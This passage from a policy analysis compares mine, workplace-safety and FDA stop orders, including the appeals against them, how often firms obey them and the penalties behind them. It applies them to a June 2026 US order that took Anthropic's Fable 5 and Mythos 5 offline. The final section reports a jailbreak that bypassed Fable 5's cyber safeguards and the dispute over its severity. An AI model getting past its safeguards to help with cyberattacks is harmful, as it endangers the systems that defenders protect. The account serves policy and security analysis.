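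A federal trial court had blocked inspectors' power to issue immediate orders because it thought the test for danger was too subjective. Inspectors had issued three such orders against one company that reviewers later overturned, and the company had lost a significant amount of money. The court also objected that the law gave the Secretary five days to answer a request for temporary relief, which lets a mine operate during a full appeal. It wanted an answer within 24 hours.

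The Supreme Court disagreed on both points. The law defined danger partly by whether a rational person would stay exposed to the hazard for as long as it took to fix. The Court thought this test was at least as specific as others it had upheld, including one for removing managers "unsafe or unfit" to run a savings association. It took the three overturned orders as a sign that the appeal system worked, but said a pattern of abuse might lead to a different result. Nobody had shown that the five days caused harm or that a faster answer was practical.

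Under the same law, a halt expires after 30 days unless officials hold a public hearing at or near the mine. A clinical hold has no such limit. An expiry date suits an activity that officials can inspect and assess within a month, but it would be risky for a drug or AI model whose dangers take longer to understand.

The US Supreme Court allowed a much longer wait in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) suspended the president of an Iowa bank about six weeks after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements to the agency and to his bank. Four days after receiving the order, he asked for a hearing, which the FDIC scheduled for 19 days later. But the law allowed the agency 30 days to hold the hearing and another 60 to decide.

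The Court unanimously upheld the 90-day limit. It considered the harm delay would do to the banker, the government's reasons for needing time, and the likelihood that the suspension was a mistake. A mistake was unlikely because a grand jury independent of the FDIC had already found probable cause that he had committed a crime. The Court added that a rushed decision could hurt a suspended banker, since an agency still in doubt might leave the suspension in place.

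Under the original 1966 law, regulators could suspend an indicted banker without a hearing before or afterwards. A court found this unconstitutional in 1976, and two years later Congress added a standard for suspensions and a right to a hearing. A law that let officials halt AI training without a hearing at any stage would be open to a similar challenge.

Under these cases, a government may act before a hearing if waiting could defeat the purpose of the law, the law defines the danger, and a prompt hearing follows. Urgency is the loosest of these conditions, since Nutrilite was harmless and the poultry could have stayed in storage. How prompt the hearing must be depends on the stop. A 90-day wait was acceptable for a banker under indictment, but would have made a hearing useless to a horse trainer suspended for 15 days.

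Acting without a prior hearing is also easier to justify when the government already has reliable evidence. The laboratory result and the indictment each partly substituted for a prior hearing. For an AI model, a failed test by an independent evaluator might do the same. An official's interpretation of the developer's reports would be weaker support for a long stop.

Some training runs take only weeks, so with a 90-day process, an order could last longer than the run would have taken before anyone decided whether the order was justified. The developer could then resume from a checkpoint, whereas Barchi could not go back and enter the races he had missed. But the developer would have paid for idle chips or found other work for them, and its competitors would have had three more months.

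### Where a stopped party can appeal

Appeal routes differ considerably among British prohibition notices, American orders to clear a mine because of imminent danger, and clinical holds.

| | British prohibition notice | US imminent danger order | FDA clinical hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 21 days | 30 days | No fixed deadline for asking the FDA to reconsider; generally six years to sue |
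| Who reviews it | An employment tribunal, then higher courts | A judge at the mine review commission, then the commissioners, then a federal appeals court | Senior FDA officials, then a federal trial court |
| Whether it stays in force | Yes, unless the tribunal suspends it | Yes, with no temporary relief | Yes, unless the FDA lifts it or a court sets it aside |
| How the reviewer decides | Decides the facts afresh, with regard for the inspector's expertise | Hears evidence, then asks whether the inspector's conclusion was reasonable | The FDA can reconsider everything; the court defers on the science |

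British employment tribunals mostly hear disputes between workers and employers, such as claims of unfair dismissal, but they also hear appeals against safety notices. They can appoint assessors to help with these appeals. A tribunal may cancel a notice, uphold it or change its terms.

An appeal against a British improvement notice, which gives an employer a deadline to fix a breach of safety law, automatically suspends the notice until the case ends. Otherwise, the employer might have to buy new equipment before the tribunal had decided whether the law required it. The deadline for complying cannot fall before the deadline for appealing, so the employer can appeal before it has to spend the money.

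A prohibition notice deals with a risk of serious injury, so an appeal does not automatically suspend it. If it did, any employer could restart a dangerous machine just by appealing. The employer must persuade the tribunal to suspend the notice, and the suspension starts only when the tribunal grants it. Breaking the notice before then is a crime, even if the tribunal later cancels the notice.

The American Mine Act is stricter. The review commission must deal quickly with appeals against imminent danger orders, but neither it nor a court can suspend such an order while the appeal is pending. For several other kinds of withdrawal order, such as one for failing to correct a violation on time, the commission can grant temporary relief if the operator is likely to win and miners will be safe.

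The ban on temporary relief does operators little harm when they can remove the hazard quickly. In the Jim Walter case, the miners cleared the methane in less than 20 minutes, but the commission did not rule on the order until three years later. A similar ban could do an AI developer great harm if nobody knew how to correct the problem that led to the order.

Miners' representatives can also appeal a decision to issue an order or to end one. This gives the people at risk some protection against an inspector who lets work resume too soon. The other two appeal routes are designed for the party that wants the stop lifted.

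A company that disagrees with a clinical hold can appeal to more senior officials at the FDA, who have the expertise to reconsider the science but work for the agency that imposed the hold. A federal court is independent, but it generally reviews only the material the FDA had when it made its decision. The court checks whether the agency considered the evidence and gave a reasonable explanation, and does not investigate for itself whether the drug is safe. Court review is even narrower for export controls, which the US government used against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

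### How often appeals succeed

Court decisions give little idea of how many stop orders reviewers overturn. The three reversals in the surface mining case all involved one company, and the US Supreme Court did not say how many orders inspectors had issued in total. In *HSE appeals*, the lawyer Gunnyeon (2018) wrote that British prohibition notices had "proven hard to overturn", even when a company could show that its practices were safe. This was Gunnyeon's impression of the years before the Chevron ruling, which made appeals easier to win.

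A reversal rate would be hard to interpret even with complete records. Fixing a hazard often costs less than hiring a lawyer, so employers probably appeal only a small, unrepresentative share of notices. They may also appeal for reasons unrelated to resuming work. HSE's side told the UK Supreme Court that a very common motive was to keep a notice off the public register, because an entry can hurt a company's reputation and its chances of winning contracts. HSE registers a notice only after the time for an appeal has passed, and doesn't register it if an appeal succeeds.

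The rate at which orders are overturned also depends on the test reviewers apply. Reviewers may overturn many orders that inspectors had good reason to issue if the test is whether the danger was real, but hardly any if it is only whether the inspector acted reasonably.

### Chevron: may a tribunal use later evidence?

The outcome of Chevron's dispute over its North Sea stairs depended on this choice. Chevron appealed in May 2013, the month after the inspection, and had the metal removed for testing in July. The expert report that cleared the stairs was not ready until March 2014.

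The tribunal would have upheld the notice, with some changes, if it had considered only what the inspector knew or should have known at the time. But when it also considered the test results, it found that there had been no risk of serious injury. It decided that it could use the results, so it cancelled the notice. HSE's inspector appealed.

British courts had disagreed about which approach was right. In a 2015 case involving the company Rotary Yorkshire, the Court of Appeal for England and Wales limited tribunals to considering what the inspector knew or ought to have known. Lord Justice Laws reasoned that an inspector may have to act in an emergency, and may be right to act on a danger that later turns out not to exist. He did not want an appeal to cast doubt on a notice that the inspector might have had a duty to serve.

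Scotland's Court of Session took the opposite view in Chevron's case. Lord Carloway thought an employer should be able to prove that the inspector had the facts wrong, however reasonable the inspector had been. He saw this as the purpose of many appeals.

In 2018 the UK Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the Scottish court. Lady Black explained that an inspector needs only an opinion to issue a notice, but that the appeal is against the notice, not the opinion. The tribunal must decide what the risk actually was on the day of the notice, and it can use any relevant evidence, including later tests.

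The inspector's lawyers argued that allowing later evidence would make appeals slower and more expensive. Lady Black replied that employers already had good reason to hurry because the notice usually stayed in force. The lawyers also said that an inspector who accepted the new evidence would not enforce the notice. But the employer could still be prosecuted and would still appear on the public register, and some inspectors might not accept the evidence at all.

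Lady Black did not think the ruling would make inspectors more timid. She reasoned that a cancelled notice was no criticism of the inspector, who often had to decide quickly and without full information, and that inspectors might even feel freer to act knowing an appeal could correct a mistake. This is plausible, but if managers or journalists counted each cancelled notice as a failure, inspectors would still have a reason to hold back.

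Chevron would probably have lost under the Jim Walter test of whether the inspector's conclusion was reasonable. The American approach makes inspectors less likely to be overruled, but it can leave an order in force against a business that was never dangerous. This does less harm when orders last for minutes, as they can in a mine, than when they could last for months.

The British approach would suit AI models well in one respect, because a developer can keep the exact checkpoint that worried the regulator and outside experts can test it months later. Chevron had less complete evidence, because nobody could tell whether the panel that an inspector had hit with an axe had been safe. But the tribunal assesses the risk on the day of the notice, so good results from a retrained model might be a reason to lift an order but would not show that the order had been a mistake.

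A business that wins its appeal is not automatically compensated for its losses from the stop. The Regulatory Enforcement and Sanctions Act 2008, which created the separate power to serve stop notices, also requires rules for the regulator to pay compensation, although ministers can limit it to certain cases and types of loss. This is fairer to inspectors than the Chicago remedy, under which the officials themselves had to defend a lawsuit. But a regulator could hesitate to stop a large AI developer if compensation for a mistaken order might use up its whole budget.

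### Vanda: what a court can do about a clinical hold

The drug company Vanda wanted to test tradipitant on people with gastroparesis, a long-term digestive disorder that causes nausea, vomiting and pain. The FDA allowed a four-week trial, and later a total of three months. Vanda wanted to extend the trial by another 12 months. Its animal studies had lasted six months in rats and three months in dogs, and the FDA said Vanda would first need a nine-month study in an animal other than a rodent. Vanda kept proposing the extension without that study. In December 2018 the FDA imposed a partial hold on the extension because there was not enough information to assess the risks.

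Vanda sued the FDA on February 5, 2019, arguing that the agency had not given an adequate scientific reason and had treated international guidance on animal studies as binding law. Just over a week later, the FDA asked the court to send the decision back so that it could reconsider Vanda's arguments and better explain its reasoning. *A Doggone Shame for Vanda* (Koblitz, 2019) reports that Vanda supported this but wanted the court to cancel the hold in the meantime. The court sent the case back for 45 days and left the hold in place.

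The FDA reached the same conclusion but gave much fuller reasons. It described signs of toxicity in Vanda's existing animal studies, compared tradipitant with a similar drug, and explained why a longer study might reveal harm that a shorter one would miss. Judge John Bates ruled for the agency on January 31, 2020 (Mezher, 2020, *Court Sides With FDA in Vanda Clinical Hold Suit*).

Vanda complained that the FDA had added new studies supporting its position while ignoring new evidence against it. In *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Food and Drug Administration*, Judge Bates held that the FDA could expand on its original reasons and did not have to consider evidence beyond what it already had. Vanda could have sent the agency its new evidence with a request to lift the hold, and the FDA would have had to answer within 30 days. Vanda had not done so because it thought a request would be "redundant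 and pointless".

The lawsuit therefore got Vanda a better explanation, but not permission to run its trial. The ruling did not settle whether taking tradipitant for a year was safe, and the FDA's point was that nobody had done the study that would show this. Chevron's tribunal had an easier question, because a strength test could show whether a staircase was sound. A court cannot correct a hold like Vanda's by examining the evidence more closely, so the company has to produce the missing evidence or persuade the agency that it is unnecessary.

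In late 2025 Vanda did persuade the FDA that an animal study was unnecessary, in a separate dispute about tradipitant. Vanda was by then testing the drug for motion sickness, and a partial hold limited the trial to 90 doses. The company used the FDA's formal dispute process, and leaders of the agency's drug centre reviewed the decision. They agreed that another six-month dog study wasn't needed because motion sickness is a short-lived reaction and not a chronic condition. The FDA lifted the hold, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Lifts Partial Clinical Hold on Tradipitant for Motion Sickness* (2025), which carried the company's announcement.

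After the lawsuit, the FDA refused to approve tradipitant for gastroparesis in September 2024, but approved it on December 30, 2025, under the name Nereus, for preventing vomiting caused by motion. The approval does not show that the 2018 hold was mistaken, because the hold concerned months of continuous use, and people take the drug for motion sickness only occasionally.

Unlike Bates, the senior officials in 2025 could reconsider the scientific judgment itself. They did not have to find that the original reviewers had acted unreasonably, so the FDA could change its position without blaming its staff. But they reviewed the case under a special agreement Vanda and the FDA had made that October, after years of disputes. A company without such an agreement might wait longer, or find senior officials less willing to overrule their colleagues.

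## Whether firms obey stop orders

A firm could obey a stop order, fix the hazard or behave better afterwards without doing the others. Suppose an inspector stops a factory press that has no guard. The factory obeys the order if it leaves the press off until the order ends. It fixes the hazard if it fits a guard. It behaves better afterwards if it also guards its other machines and keeps them guarded. A factory that runs the press at night until the guard arrives, then fits it, has fixed the hazard but disobeyed the order.

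Regulators keep different records on each, and none of the three discussed here appears to publish a figure for how often firms obey.

| | British prohibition notices | US mine withdrawal orders | FDA clinical holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying the order | Prosecutions for breaches | Citations for breaches | Warning letters and a few prosecutions |
| Fixing the hazard | No routine record, since an employer may restart without a check | An inspector confirms the fix before ending an order | The FDA reviews each response but publishes few totals |
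| Behaving better afterwards | Later notices and convictions | Each mine's violation history, in a public database | Later inspections, if there are any |

### Firms that ignored an order

HSE does prosecute employers that break prohibition notices. In September 2022 its inspectors visited a former pub in London that a construction company was converting into flats, according to HSE's *Director and company fined after failing to comply with enforcement notices* (2026). They found that workers were at risk of falling and served notices. Over the next 12 months they found more breaches and served more notices. The company pleaded guilty to two counts of failing to comply with a prohibition notice and one of failing to plan and manage the work properly. In January 2026, more than three years after the first visit, a court fined the company £7,200 and its director £10,800.

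American mine inspectors call the same offence "working in the face of" an order. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission's *BC Quarries, LLC v. Secretary of Labor* describes how an inspector caught a Pennsylvania stone quarry doing it. On June 16, 2020, he ordered the quarry to stop using an excavator with a broken horn and travel alarm. Photographs of the excavator's hour meter from June 18 and June 30 showed that the machine had run for 23.4 hours between those dates. The government did not seek a penalty for this breach, and the judge declined to add one.

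The quarry also kept using two diesel tanks that another order had taken out of service because they lacked warning signs. At some point someone wrote "no smoking" on one of them with a thin black marker, but the judge did not consider this readily visible on a rust-coloured tank. The judge still gave the quarry some credit for good faith because it had tried to label the tanks. The quarry may have ignored the order because it did not think a missing sign was a good enough reason to stop using them.

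Doctors have also given patients drugs during clinical holds. FDA's *Faro Ted Owiesy* (2018), a warning letter to a California doctor, states that the agency put his proposed trial on hold by telephone on August 10, 2017. He said he understood that he could not start. He gave the drug to a patient a few hours later, and to five more over the next 11 days. The FDA then spent months corresponding with him about how to lift the hold. Its letter records the breach as a finding of an inspection in June 2018, ten months after the call. The doctor explained that he had been waiting for the reasons in writing, which the FDA sent in September 2017.

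Another Californian doctor, Benedict Liao, carried on for much longer after FDA holds. The agency put two of his applications to test a supposed cancer cure on hold, one in 2011 and the other, which he had submitted under a false name, in 2012. He went on giving and selling the product, at about $2,000 a bottle, until January 2018 (Chapman, 2022, *Five FDA Warning Letters Issued in Four Years for Fraudulent Cancer Drug*). In 2021 a jury convicted him on 26 counts of wire fraud or illegal drug sales (Natural Products Insider, *Physician who sold cancer treatment as ‘supplement’ convicted of fraud*). Prosecutors used the holds as evidence, but the convictions were for deceiving customers and selling them the drug.

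### Why known breaches do not give a compliance rate

These cases came to light because an inspector visited, a machine kept a record or patients had paid for something, so the figures omit any firm that disobeyed in private and left no trace.

When a fire broke out in an Illinois mine in August 2021, managers kept coal production going during parts of three shifts while they tried to put it out, according to the Justice Department's *Former Manager of Illinois Mine Pleads Guilty*. They then falsely told the hourly workers that a conveyor belt had broken and sent them home. MSHA learned of the fire from an anonymous tip and ordered everyone out. Over the next few days, some of those involved went back in twice without permission. They did not wear the devices that track miners' locations, and they made false entries in the mine's records.

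One former manager pleaded guilty to conspiracy in August 2025. A year later a grand jury indicted four more managers and supervisors, whose cases have not been decided. The indictment alleges that going back in was partly meant to fool the underground gas detectors so that MSHA would let mining resume, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Four Managers and Supervisors of Illinois Mine Indicted* (2026). If that had worked, MSHA's files would have shown that the mine obeyed the order, fixed the hazard and reopened.

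Even a complete list of known breaches would not give a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many orders inspectors checked. Suppose a regulator issues 1,200 stop orders in a year, revisits 300 of the sites and finds 15 firms still working. Dividing 15 by 1,200 gives a breach rate of about 1%, but assumes that all 900 unvisited firms obeyed. The rate among the firms it checked is 5%. The rate for the whole group may be lower if inspectors revisit the firms they trust least, or higher if firms stop work when they see an inspector coming. A regulator could get a much better estimate by revisiting randomly chosen sites unannounced. We can't yet estimate a rate for AI models, since Anthropic's compliance in June 2026 is a single case.

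### Upper Big Branch: fixing hazards without behaving better

In 2009 MSHA issued 48 withdrawal orders at Upper Big Branch, a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia, for repeated serious violations that the operator knew about or should have known about. That was almost 19 times the national rate, according to MSHA's *Briefing by Department of Labor, Mine Safety and Health Administration on Disaster* (2010). Under these and other orders, inspectors closed all or part of the mine more than 60 times in 2009 and early 2010, according to SEJ's *Mine Received 61 Closure Orders Prior To Disaster* (2010). On April 5, 2010, an explosion there killed 29 miners.

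In its briefing, MSHA does not accuse Massey of continuing work that any of these orders had stopped. Inspectors were at the mine on 180 days in 2009, so Massey would have found it hard to do this often without being noticed. MSHA complained instead that Massey failed to deal with violations "over and over again until a federal mine inspector ordered it done". The company seems to have fixed what the orders told it to fix and then let the same problems return. On April 15, 2009, for example, an inspector found no up-to-date record that anyone had checked one area of the mine before the day shift. MSHA's *Mine Citation/Order* (2009) records that this was the 11th citation for the same condition since January 1, or about one every ten days.

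The Mine Act provides a "pattern status" for repeat offenders, and MSHA warned the Upper Big Branch mine in December 2007 that it might receive it. Under the agency's policy at the time, a mine could avoid that status by cutting its serious violations by 30%, so a mine with 100 could avoid it with 70 remaining. Upper Big Branch made the required cut.

The mine also contested 97% of its serious citations in 2007. MSHA counted only violations that had become final, and the average contested case took more than 500 days because the review commission had a backlog of 16,000. In October 2009 a computer error kept the mine off the warning list when it should have been on it. MSHA thought this made no difference, because the mine again cut its serious violations by more than 30% within the time allowed. Only one mine in the country had ever reached pattern status by then, and MSHA had to revoke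 it after the operator successfully contested one of the violations. (The first listings that lasted came in 2011.)

The 60 closures may have prevented an earlier disaster, but they did not make Massey run the mine safely. Six months after the explosion, inspectors on a surprise visit to another Massey mine issued 11 closure orders for failings including poor ventilation and missing air readings. The company fixed all 11 hazards, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA's Fight with Massey Energy Continues* (2010). A regulator that measured success by the share of hazards fixed would have given Massey a perfect score for that visit.

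The same could happen with an order to halt AI training until a developer closes a particular security hole. The developer might close it within a day and open another in its next run. A rule that counted repeated failures against the developer would help only if appeals could not delay it for years.

### Evidence that enforcement changes conduct

The evidence on inspections is better than the evidence on stop orders. California's safety regulator picks some workplaces for inspection at random, which gave researchers something close to a clinical trial. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Random selection matters because inspectors usually go to dangerous places, which can make inspections look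 useless or even harmful.

Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales or credit ratings. The reduction in injuries is worthwhile, but most injuries still happened.

Penalties also seem to matter. A 2016 review of 43 studies of workplace safety policy reported strong evidence that inspections reduce injuries when they lead to penalties, and weaker evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues were less confident. In their review, *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, they called for better-designed studies, such as randomised trials, to establish what enforcement achieves.

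All of this research tests inspections and penalties, not stop orders. Inspectors may have closed off a machine on some of the Californian visits, but the main result averages those visits with others that ended in a fine or no action. The study also measured injuries, which could fall even if some firms ignored orders, or stay the same even if every firm obeyed. A randomised trial of stop orders would be hard to justify, because it would mean leaving some workers in unsupported trenches for comparison.

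### Tesla and Sarepta: two open refusals

In March 2020 six counties around San Francisco barred nonessential manufacturing to slow the spread of COVID-19, and Tesla shut its car plant in Fremont. On May 8 California's governor eased the state's rules on manufacturing, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, planned to reopen that afternoon. Counties could set stricter rules than the state, and Alameda County told Tesla that it "must not reopen", according to the Los Angeles Times article *It’s not safe to reopen Tesla factory, Alameda County tells Elon Musk* (2020). The original order was closer to a moratorium than a stop order because it covered a whole sector, but the county's instruction to Tesla applied to one plant.

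Tesla sued Alameda County. On Monday, May 11, Musk announced that the plant was running again and wrote, "If anyone is arrested, I ask that it only be me", according to KQED's *As Elon Musk Feuds With Alameda County, Tesla Reopens Fremont Plant* (2020). By early Wednesday the county had agreed to let Tesla start making vehicles the following Monday if it took certain precautions, which local police would check. KQED reported that it was unclear whether Tesla would be punished for reopening early. Local officials called the plant's activity in the meantime "minimum basic operations", according to KQED's *Tesla Reopens, But Battle Between Carmaker and Alameda County Isn't Over* (2020). That description let the county avoid a confrontation with an employer of thousands.

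On Friday, July 18, 2025, the FDA asked the drug company Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys, its gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. Sarepta refused but gave way within three days. Before the request, two patients who could no longer walk had died of acute liver failure after treatment with Elevidys, and Sarepta had stopped supplying it for patients like them. A third person then died in a trial of a related Sarepta therapy for a different disease.

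Sarepta declined to stop shipments for patients who could still walk. Its *Duchenne Community Letter* (2025) argued that the third death involved a different therapy, dose and manufacturing process. The FDA had requested the stop rather than ordered it, so Sarepta broke no law by refusing. But on the same day the FDA revoked a designation it had given Sarepta's gene therapy technology a month earlier, as BioSpace's *Sarepta Stands Ground Against HHS Request To Stop Elevidys Shipments* reported. The FDA also put the company's trials for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, the other disease, on clinical hold, according to AABB's *Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths* (2025).

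On Monday, Sarepta announced that it would pause all US shipments from the close of business the next day. It said the pause would give it time to answer the FDA's questions and finish revising the drug's safety label, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Update on ELEVIDYS Shipments in the U.S* (2025). About a week later, the FDA recommended resuming shipments for patients who could walk, after concluding that the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil was unrelated to the drug, according to AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025). The pause for other patients continued.

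Whether an order is legally binding is a poor guide to whether a firm will obey it. Tesla defied a binding instruction and got most of what it wanted, while Sarepta soon complied with a request it was free to refuse.

### What makes obedience more likely

Part of the difference between the two companies was how much they needed from the regulator. Sarepta needed the FDA to lift the holds on its trials, agree the new label and approve any future drugs. Tesla needed very little from a county health department once the pandemic had passed. Massey was in between. It needed MSHA's approval for its ventilation plans and could not reopen a closed area without an inspector, which may explain why it complied with individual orders. But MSHA could not take away its right to mine coal. An AI developer that needs no approval for its next model would be in Tesla's position unless it wanted something else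 from the government, such as contracts or export licences.

Customers can add to the pressure to obey. Hospitals and doctors decide whether to use Elevidys, and some might have stopped after the FDA publicly asked for a halt, even if Sarepta had kept shipping it. Tesla's buyers had no comparable reason to worry, because the risk fell on its workers. Customers would probably react more to a stop order about a flaw in an AI product than to one about an unreleased model, which they have never used.

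Penalties matter too, but a fixed fine can be too small to deter a firm. Let *g* be what a firm gains each day by ignoring an order, *t* the number of days it does so, *d* the chance that the authority finds out and *F* the fine. Considering only money, the firm profits from disobeying if:

*g* × *t* > *d* × *F*

With a fixed fine, each extra day of work adds to the gain but not to the penalty, so a firm that has already broken an order has little reason to stop. A daily penalty, *f*, grows with the breach. The days then cancel out, and the penalty deters the firm only if:

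*f* > *g* / *d*

If halting a training run costs a developer $2 million a day and the authority has a 50% chance of discovering a breach, the daily penalty must exceed $4 million to deter one. If the chance is 10%, it must exceed $20 million. The London building firm and its director paid a total of £18,000 in fines, which might be less than the cost of leaving a building site idle for a few weeks.

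Daily penalties do not always work quickly. In 1994 a mine operator refused to post a form naming two union officials as miners' representatives, although an inspector had given it 15 minutes to comply. MSHA waited more than a month to start charging a daily penalty. The operator then held out for about two more weeks, until the review commission denied its request for temporary relief, according to Merlin (1997), a judge at the commission. That denial seems to have mattered at least as much as the money.

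Personal liability falls on the people who make the decision. The London director paid more than his company did, and the Illinois manager who pleaded guilty faced up to five years in prison. An executive might risk the company's money but not a prison sentence. But the threat of prison also gives managers a reason to destroy evidence. When MSHA began collecting the portable gas detectors that miners had worn during the Illinois fire, one conspirator allegedly urged another to get rid of his. And Musk's offer to be arrested suggests that he doubted the county would arrest him.

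The effect of both kinds of penalty depends on the chance of detection, and inspectors on site help most by raising that chance. They can see whether people are working in a closed part of a mine, so their visits make it riskier to restart early. But even 180 days of inspection in a year did not make Upper Big Branch safe. MSHA's investigation found that staff at the mine had warned people underground when inspectors arrived, which gave them time to hide or correct problems.

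Automatic records are harder to evade than inspections. The quarry's excavator logged its hours when no inspector was there, and the operator offered nothing to contradict the meter. Checking that a training run has stopped would probably rely on similar records, since an inspector in a data centre could not tell by looking what the chips were computing. But people can evade automatic records too, as the Illinois managers did by leaving their tracking devices behind.

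## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake but obeyed it within five hours. The models stayed offline for at least two weeks and came back after private negotiations.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went only to a small group of trusted organizations to help them defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests likely to help with a cyberattack.

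A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). But relations were already bad. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use the models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. After officials approved 111 organizations for access to an earlier Mythos model, Anthropic added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, as Herrera and Nolan recount in *The week that changed AI* (2026).

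On Thursday, June 11, Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. The White House asked the NSA to check Amazon's finding, and the agency concluded that a user could remove the safeguards, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*.

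An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. But an Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details.

The models were still running when that deadline passed. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could access either model. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline worldwide.

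### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic cut off all users, although the order did not forbid Americans to use the models. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's home country, even if the person is in the United States. This "deemed export" rule covered foreign students, tourists and Anthropic's own foreign staff, though not permanent residents. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could not block only the people the rule covered.

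The order therefore had a much wider effect than its wording required. By contrast, a California safety inspector who closes off a dangerous saw must leave the rest of the factory open. Lutnick might have kept the models available to Americans by giving Anthropic time to build a nationality check, but foreign users would still have had access in the meantime.

Anthropic kept the weights under the order, and the reported terms did not stop it from training a successor. Its American staff could still use both models internally, but its foreign staff could not. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) warned that export controls on the weights could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A mine withdrawal order exempts the people removing the hazard, but Lutnick did not exempt Anthropic's foreign staff until two weeks later, and then only for Mythos 5.

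### Two accounts of the evidence

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's version on X, where he described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". He wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the government had then acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware. Other officials said the technique gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more powerful model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything.

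Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any jailbreak.

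Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. More than 100 security experts similarly argued in an open letter to Lutnick that models of this class were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, according to SC Media.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested the examples from Amazon's report on other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do that too, even Claude Haiku 4.5.

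Both accounts could be partly right. The NSA reportedly found that the safeguards could fail, while Anthropic tested whether the failure gave an attacker anything new. If attackers could get the same help from models that nobody had restricted, taking Fable 5 offline prevented little harm, even if its safeguards had failed badly.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the tests, and the government has published no evidence against them. But the report showed only what Amazon's researchers had got out of Fable 5 so far, and officials may have feared that a more determined attacker would reach abilities that only a Mythos model had. That fear could justify a stop of a few days while experts investigated, though it is weaker support for a stop with no end date.

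### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday, June 16, the talks were deadlocked. Sacks had said that the administration wanted to lift the order once Anthropic patched the jailbreak. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were instead insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods. A developer can patch a jailbreak, but an order that stays in force until safeguards are impossible to bypass would be a ban.

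On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to an approved list of users. The list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. Several agencies had judged it safe to release, but the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet agreed (Axios, *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon*, 2026). Lifting the order seems to have required several agencies to agree, even though one department had been able to impose it alone.

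Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models, examined the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI also considered the old safeguards strong, it is hard to tell how much the new classifier influenced the decision.

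According to DW, Anthropic also agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. In its own announcement, Anthropic offered government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and a share of its computing power.

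Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score how serious a jailbreak is. One proposed criterion, which was the main point in dispute in June, is how much more an attacker could do with the jailbreak than with widely available tools. The others are how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily someone could discover the technique.

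### Whether export law covered the models

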